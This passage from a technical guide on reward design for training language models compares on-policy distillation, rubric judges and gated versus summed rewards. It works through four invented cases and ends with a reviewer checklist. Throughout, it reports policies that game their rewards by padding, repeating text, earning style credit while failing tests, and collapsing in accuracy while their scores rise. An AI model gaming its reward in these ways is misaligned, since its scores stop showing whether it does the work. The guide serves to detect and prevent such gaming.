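| GPT-4o-mini as judge, with rubrics | 10,000 | 28.3 |
| Reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 |
| RLVRR | 10,000 | 31.1 |

RLVRR beats SFT with ten times the data by only 0.6 points, which is too small a gap for the paper's word "substantially". The gain over SFT on the same number of prompts is more useful to a developer with few examples. It also appears on IFEval, a benchmark graded by a program, where RLVRR scored 37.7 and SFT scored 31.8. Preparing the checks cost about $21, and each training step took less than 1% longer with them than with random rewards.

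The checks don't account for what a sentence means, though. "We will not refund your second night" earns full marks for that point because it contains the right keywords in the right order. The references in the experiment came from GPT-4o-mini, so the results also don't show how well the method captures what makes a human expert's answer good.

### A stronger model scoring every token

On-policy distillation replaces written expert answers with an expert model, called the teacher. The policy writes a rollout, and the teacher reads it and computes how probable it would have found each token. The reward for token yₜ is

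log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_policy(yₜ)

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is −1.61. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is 0.18. The policy therefore gets feedback on every token, as in SFT, but on text it wrote itself.

On-policy distillation can be very efficient. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites results for the Qwen3 models in which an 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME after SFT. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. These figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so the saving applies only when a teacher is already available.

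Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" because a high score always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the policy's behavior. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that this doesn't guarantee good answers. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. By the end, 99.4% of the trained model's answers reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, although the teacher almost never wrote such text. This is probably because the teacher scores each token given all the text before it, and once a passage has begun to repeat, another repetition is the most predictable continuation. Similarly, in one of Thinking Machines' examples, the teacher barely penalized a wrong final answer because it followed from earlier mistakes.

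Leaving overlong rollouts out of the update raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. A first round of SFT also helped, because the policy must already produce roughly the right kind of text. The version in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares the policy and the teacher only on the policy's 16 most likely tokens at each position, so a token that is likely only under the teacher may never be compared.

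Cui and colleagues also tested whether training let the policy solve new problems. In two successful runs, the policy became much more accurate on competition math, but they found no problem that it could solve and the starting model couldn't, given up to 1,024 attempts. Both teachers had been trained from the same starting model, so they may have had few new abilities to pass on. A larger teacher might extend what the policy can do, although copying it doesn't directly train the policy to surpass it.

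### When the extra work pays off

All of these methods still require grading the result. Cai and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its performance on validation problems, and Bou and colleagues reported the best accuracy reached on held-out problems. Both groups used a verifier to grade answers on their math tasks. For hotel replies, a developer would need experts to do the grading, and the stopping rule and human review described for LLM judges apply here too.

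SFT is still the right first step with a small set of examples. Cai and colleagues had about 40,000 poems and more than 100,000 problems for each math task, but with only 200 hotel replies, a critic could memorize the manager's answers. RARO also needs much more computing power than SFT. Cai and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models on 32 GPUs with RARO and 8 with SFT, and each RARO step took 15–32% longer than a step with a verifier.

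If SFT has stopped improving the model, the choice depends on what the developer has:

- **A stronger model with readable token probabilities:** on-policy distillation is the most promising option, starting from an SFT checkpoint and with a limit on overlong answers.
- **Short reference answers that are hard to match by rule:** an answer-probability reward is worth trying if the policy already gives the right answers a reasonable probability. Countdown shows what happens otherwise, as accuracy went only from 2.0% to 2.2%.
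- **Long reference answers whose key facts matter more than their wording:** RLVRR is cheap enough to test against SFT on the same prompts, as long as people read the highest-scoring answers for reversed meanings.
- **Thousands of expert answers without the reasoning behind them:** RARO or RAL may be worth the trouble if the task benefits from reasoning and experts can judge the results.

If a program can check part of the task, the developer should keep that check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a verifier's score by the score of a critic trained on human demonstrations to get the reward. An answer that fails the verifier gets no reward, however much it resembles an expert's.

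## Combining the methods: four worked tasks

When a task needs more than one check, the developer can combine the scores in a weighted sum or use a gate, which counts the rubric's score only if the program's check passes. The developer can also keep the graders apart by training on a mix of tasks, each with its own grader.

### Weighted sums and gates

Suppose a coding task has tests with a weight of 0.7 and a style rubric with a weight of 0.3. T is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, and S is the style score, from 0 to 1:

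- Sum: R = 0.7T + 0.3S
- Gate: R = T × (0.7 + 0.3S)

Under the sum, a solution that fails its tests can still earn 0.3. A correct solution earns at least 0.7, so this looks harmless. The trouble starts when GRPO compares the rollouts in a group. In each of these groups of eight, one rollout has perfect style and the other seven have a style score of 0.5:

| Group | Rollout | Advantage under the sum | Advantage under the gate |
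|---|---|---|---|
| None pass | Perfect style | 2.65 | 0 |
| | The other seven | −0.38 | 0 |
| One passes | The one that passes, style 0.5 | 2.58 | 2.65 |
| | Fails, perfect style | 0.19 | −0.38 |
| | The other six | −0.46 | −0.38 |
| All pass | Perfect style | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| | The other seven | −0.38 | −0.38 |

When every rollout in a group fails, the summed reward trains only style, at full strength. Reducing the style weight to 0.03 wouldn't help, because GRPO's scaling cancels the reduction. At a pass rate of 2%, every rollout fails in most groups, so most updates would train only style. With the gate, those groups have no effect on training.

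When all eight rollouts pass, the gate has no such effect, and the rubric alone determines what the policy learns. This happens in 43% of groups at a pass rate of 90%. If a judge applies the rubric, the judge's errors matter more as the policy improves.

Partial credit makes a weighted sum riskier. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, the documentation for a library of reward components, gives the share of tests passed a weight of 0.7 and a simple style check, which returns 0.6 or 1, a weight of 0.3. A program that passes 85% of its tests with perfect style scores 0.895 and outscores a fully correct program with poor style, which gets 0.88. The complete example applies the sum to any code that compiles, so a program that compiles but fails every test still earns at least 0.18. The library can also stop grading as soon as a gate fails, which avoids calling a judge on broken code.

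Some published rewards use gates. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do banking work, one failed mandatory requirement sets the whole reward to zero, and a failed program check overrides the judge on the same criterion. Verma switched to a reward gated on correctness after a search agent learned to exploit a sum of several rewards. A gate can still leave part of the reward uncovered. *StructReward* (2026) gives credit for reasoning only if the final answer is right, but it gives up to 0.10 for format even if the answer is wrong. If every answer in a group is wrong, training can improve only the format.

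A gate suits a requirement that makes the rest of the answer worthless if it isn't met, while qualities that are useful independently can be summed. Separate tasks avoid the need to combine scores, since GRPO compares only rollouts of the same prompt, but the developer then has to choose how many tasks of each kind to include.

### Do program and rubric rewards work better together?

The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues concludes that rubrics complement automatic checks. One of the studies behind that conclusion is by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model on science questions. Some questions had answers that a program could check, and others had rubrics. Two newer studies combine the graders within a task:

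| Study and test | Program only | Rubric only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Lin and colleagues, multiple-choice science | 52.4% | 50.8% | 54.2% |
| The same questions without answer options | 20.8% | 23.6% | 24.9% |
| Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, olympiad math | 46.3% | 44.0%, then collapse | 46.7% with a gate, 51.3% with separate advantages |
| Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, average of 15 image benchmarks | 76.4–77.4 | not reported | 77.7–78.2 |

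The mixed run had 153,000 questions and the others had 100,000, so the extra data may explain some or all of the gain in the science result.

Tan and colleagues used the same math problems throughout, so their comparison is cleaner. When the judge's rubric score was the only reward, the policy wrote longer and longer answers, and its accuracy eventually fell to 2.4% while the reward approached its maximum. A gate prevented the collapse but hardly improved on checking answers alone. Their own method adds two advantages. One compares right answers with wrong ones across the whole group, and the other compares the quality of reasoning among the right answers only.

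This makes the judge's opinion count for more, which can be a drawback. Suppose four of eight answers are right, and the judge gives three of them full marks and the fourth half marks. The fourth answer's advantage is 0.13 with a gate and −0.73 with Tan and colleagues' method, which gives a wrong answer −1. If the judge was mistaken, their method pushes the policy away from a good solution almost as hard as from a wrong one.

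Yu and colleagues choose a grader for each criterion. Where possible, a language model extracts a value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct value. A judge grades the other criteria, and failing an essential criterion sets the reward to zero. Without the program's comparison, 21.2% of deliberately deceptive answers got credit, up from 18.0%. The gain over program-only rewards was 0.8 to 1.7 points, but they selected each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks they report, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

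More rewards don't always help. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) added format, syntax, static-analysis and similarity scores to a reward for passing tests. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.9% of a set of short Python problems with all five rewards and 91.5% with tests alone, a difference of one problem. Training lowered the score of another model, which generates code by gradual refinement instead of left to right, from 65.2% to 58.5% with all five rewards and to 59.1% with tests alone. The study used no LLM judge, so the results are weak evidence about rubrics. They suggest that a second reward is worth adding only if it measures something important that the tests miss.

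### What published training recipes use

In model reports from 2025 and 2026, the choice of grader mostly depends on the kind of task. *DeepSeek-R1* used test cases for code and answer checks for math. For general requests, such as writing, it used reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. *Step 3.5 Flash* compared open-ended responses with a fixed reference response.

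SFT is a separate stage in these recipes. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples after the first round of reinforcement learning. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning answers that had passed a filter, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions.

In a research paper rather than a model report, Chen, Lin and colleagues got most of their gain on the multiple-choice science test from SFT. They collected answers from several open models and selected a million with the most varied wording. SFT on these answers raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from about 37% to 59.2%, and reinforcement learning with program-checked answers added 3.3 points. During reinforcement learning, if the policy answered a question correctly more than 90% of the time, they replaced that question with a harder one.

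The four cases below apply these methods. Their audit results, pass rates and prices are invented, except where the text names a source.

### Fixing a bug in a repository

A software company wants a model to fix bugs in its own code. It has 800 past bugs with tests, so the task belongs to the first class, where a program can check the result. The grader is the patch-testing program outlined earlier. The likely errors are tests that require a function name missing from the bug report, tests that check too little, and leaks from the project's history.

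Engineers fix 60 of the bugs using only the reports. The tests reject six valid fixes, all because the tests rely on names missing from the reports, so the company adds those names. The policy passes the tests on 6% of its attempts. Engineers then read 200 of the accepted patches and find eight wrong, or 4%, which is low enough to start training. About 3% of runs crash for reasons unrelated to the patch. Scoring those as failures would penalize good patches, so the company leaves them out of the group, as *ExecCritic* (2026) does when training a model to write tests.

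The company chooses reinforcement learning with the tests as the only reward. With 16 rollouts per bug, 63% of groups contain at least one success. If the company added a style rubric with a weight of 0.3, the other 37% would train the model on style alone, because all their rollouts fail the tests and only their style scores would differ. If reviewers later complain about unreadable patches, the company can add the rubric and count its score only for patches that pass the tests.

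| Cost | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tasks | 800 × $150 | $120,000 |
| Rollouts and tests | 300 steps × 512 × $0.30 | $46,080 |
| Alternative: recorded demonstrations | 800 × 2 hours × $100 | $160,000 |

The two approaches cost about the same, but the company can use the tests again to train and evaluate its next model.

The choice would change if the policy failed all 128 attempts on most bugs. Verma had a similar problem when training a 14-billion-parameter model on repository bugs. The training became stable but did not teach the model to solve them, and Verma turned to on-policy distillation. The company should also stop training and repair the tests if a later reading finds that the share of accepted patches that are wrong has risen well above 4%.

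### Answering a patient's question

A health service wants a model to answer questions such as "My baby has a fever". Physicians can list what a good answer needs, which puts the task in the third class, and the obvious grader is a judge with a rubric. The most important criterion is whether the answer clearly tells the patient to seek urgent care when necessary. A judge may give credit for a warning buried in a long answer. If the criterion scores are summed, the policy can also make up for a missing warning by adding easy advice.

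The rubric gives 5 points for the warning and 1 point for each of 12 smaller items. An answer with all 12 items but no warning scores 12/17, or 0.71. A short answer with the warning and four other items scores 9/17, or 0.53. Because the rubric scores the answer without the warning higher, it fails its audit before anyone tests the judge. The judge also does badly. It credits a clear warning in 27 of 150 answers where two physicians agree that the warning is missing or buried.

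*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports what happens when a model trains on this kind of sum. Its researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, then measured how well its answers covered detailed rubrics (coverage) and whether they met a separate set of criteria written by physicians (appropriateness):

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
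| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| SFT on example answers | not reported on the same items | 66.3 |

After training on the sum, the model answered the question about the baby's fever with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for it. Neither limiting the length of answers nor giving important criteria more weight helped much. Grouping the criteria worked better because easy items no longer earned points on their own. A judge that read the whole list and gave one score did about as well as the rewritten groups, so strict gates aren't the only remedy. But every policy trained with a rubric reward gave less appropriate answers than the untrained model.

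These scores are a good reason for the health service to choose SFT, but an LLM judge produced them, so they don't prove that patients would get better care from the SFT model. SFT also lowered the model's score on a medical exam from 65.2% to 59.5%, so the evaluation has to test medical knowledge.

At $150 an hour, paying physicians to write 600 answers at 20 minutes each costs $30,000, and a six-minute review of each answer by a colleague adds $9,000. Auditing a judge would cost more, because having two physicians each label all 600 answers at ten minutes per answer costs $30,000, and labeling as many again during training would bring the total to $60,000. Chen and colleagues' survey cites a study in which refined model-written rubrics ranked answers as consistently as physicians do, at a thousandth of the cost. Cheaper rubrics wouldn't change this decision, because the judge failed the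 audit on accuracy.

A short pilot could reverse this decision. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness under the sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, so a pilot of that length can reveal the problem before a longer run. The health service could start from the SFT model, put a gate on the warning and train for 50 steps. If physicians then prefer the new answers on at least 58% of 200 questions in a blind comparison, and find no more missed warnings than before, a longer run is worth considering.

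### Writing a cited research report

A consulting firm wants reports of about ten pages with 40 citations. This task has to be split. A program can check whether the policy opened every page it cites. A judge that sees the cited passage can decide whether the passage supports the claim. Checking whether the report covers the necessary points requires a rubric, and assessing the quality of the whole argument requires a reader.

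The firm uses this reward:

R = G × (0.5C + 0.5Q)

G is 1 if the policy opened every page it cites and 0 otherwise. C is the share of ten randomly chosen claims that their sources support, and Q is the rubric score. The formula resembles the one in *Bank-World*, which multiplies a gate by a score weighted half on program checks and half on a rubric.

The gate has to be narrow. It should fail a report for citing a page the policy never opened, but not for a broken link, which may not be the policy's fault. If the gate also required every link to work when the grader runs, and each link had a 98% chance of working, only 45% of reports with 40 honest citations would pass.

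Copying and padding are the most likely ways to exploit this reward. The policy could also raise C by making only a few safe claims, so the rubric has to require enough content. Readers also expect things they never ask for. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark for research reports in which these unstated requirements made up 39.4% of the criteria. Experts spent more than 2,800 hours writing its roughly 2,600 criteria. At an hour per criterion and $100 an hour, rubrics with 20 criteria for each of 300 prompts would cost $600,000. The firm instead has a model draft the rubrics from experts' notes, and an expert spends an hour correcting each rubric.

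In the audit, the judge accepts 93% of supported claims and 18 of 300 unsupported ones, or 6%. It does worse on one rubric criterion, giving credit to 31% of reports that mention a counterargument without answering it. After the firm splits that criterion in two, that rate falls to 7% on new reports. The audit also finds that only 5% of the untrained policy's reports pass the gate, so about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no passing report and provide no training signal.

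The firm therefore starts with SFT on 200 reports that experts have corrected. This raises the share passing the gate to 85%, and reinforcement learning follows for 150 steps of 128 rollouts:

| Cost | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 200 × 3 hours × $100 | $60,000 |
| Correcting rubrics | 300 × 1 hour × $100 | $30,000 |
| Rollouts | 19,200 × $1.50 | $28,800 |
| Judge | 19,200 × 30 verdicts × $0.005 | $2,880 |
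| Experts reading reports during training | 6 checks × 40 × 1 hour × $100 | $24,000 |
| Total | | $145,680 |

The judge accounts for only 2% of the budget. A judge that cost ten times as much would still be affordable, so there is little reason to use a weaker one to save money.

At each check, experts compare 40 new reports with the SFT model's reports on the same prompts. If they prefer the SFT model's report in at least 26 of the 40 comparisons at two checks in a row, the firm stops training and keeps the SFT model. A steady rise in copied text would be a reason to check sooner. Chen and colleagues also describe DR Tulu, a research system whose developers add criteria during training to penalize exploits as they appear. The firm could do the same if it audits each new criterion.

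### Proposing a research direction

A foundation wants a model to propose research directions whose value will show only in five to ten years. Nobody can grade that value in time, so the task belongs to the fifth class. A rubric can still check whether the plan is clear, feasible and aware of earlier work. Chen and colleagues cite work that extracted such rubrics automatically and used them as rewards for research planning, with some transfer from medicine to machine learning. But a plan can meet all these criteria and still lead nowhere. They also cite a study of sales conversations in which some rubric scores were closely related to whether the customer bought anything and others were almost unrelated. The foundation would have to wait years to learn which of its criteria predict a proposal's value.

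A reward based on the rubric would probably favor proposals that sound careful and resemble recently successful work. To see whether a judge can do better, the foundation collects 200 pairs of old proposals in which one direction proved more fruitful. Senior researchers who don't know the field's later history pick the better one 57% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing because the margin of error with 200 pairs is about 7 points. The judge picks correctly 66% of the time, but only 52% of the time on the 80 pairs whose outcomes became known after its training data ended. It may have done better on the other 120 only because it remembered their outcomes from training.

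The foundation chooses demonstrations. Researchers with a good record write proposals and explain which alternatives they rejected and why. At $150 an hour, with six hours of writing and one of review, each proposal costs $1,050. The foundation starts with 50, for $52,500, and plans to buy 100 more only if researchers prefer the trained model's proposals. A program checks that budgets add up and that cited work exists, and the rubric screens out incoherent plans, but neither is used as a reward. This training can teach the model to write a well-argued proposal, but it can't establish that the proposed directions are good, so people still have to choose among them.

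The decision would change if an early result predicted later success. Suppose a one-week pilot experiment costs $200 and correctly predicts the more fruitful direction in at least 65% of 400 past pairs. Using pilots as a reward would cost $25,600 for every step of 128 rollouts, which is too much for most budgets. The foundation could instead run pilots once on 500 proposals, for $100,000, and use the best proposals as new demonstrations.

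### A procedure for challenging someone else's choice

A reviewer can ask the following questions, in order, about any proposal to train a model. The team should answer with examples and numbers, since a description of the method can hide most of the faults. One bad answer is enough to send the proposal back.

| | Ask the team | Send the proposal back if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Show me 20 of the policy's own attempts without their scores. | You and a second expert can't agree on which are good, or you agree with each other but not with the grader |
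| 2 | Which parts does a judge check that a program could check? | The team hasn't tried a program, a reference answer or a different output format |
| 3 | What reward do an empty answer, a long wrong answer and a short right answer get? | Either of the bad answers scores at least as high as the right one |
| 4 | What does the policy learn from a group in which every attempt fails the main requirement? | It learns style, length or format |
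| 5 | How many bad answers did experts label for each criterion, and how many did the grader accept? | The team has only an overall agreement figure, or the answers came from another model |
| 6 | What share of groups contains both good and bad attempts? | It is close to zero, and the plan has no demonstrations or easier tasks to start with |
| 7 | What would the same money buy in demonstrations? | Nobody has compared the plan with SFT, including the cost of audits during training |
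| 8 | If you chose demonstrations, who wrote and checked them, and which grader did you rule out? | Nobody can trace the examples, or a program could have graded the task |
| 9 | Who compares the final model with the starting model, and on what? | The judge that supplied the reward makes the comparison, or nobody tests the model's other skills |
| 10 | What result would make you change your mind, and who can stop the run? | The team can't name a number and a person |

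A reviewer can settle questions 3 and 4 in an hour, using only the reward formula and a few made-up answers, before anyone pays for labels or computing time.
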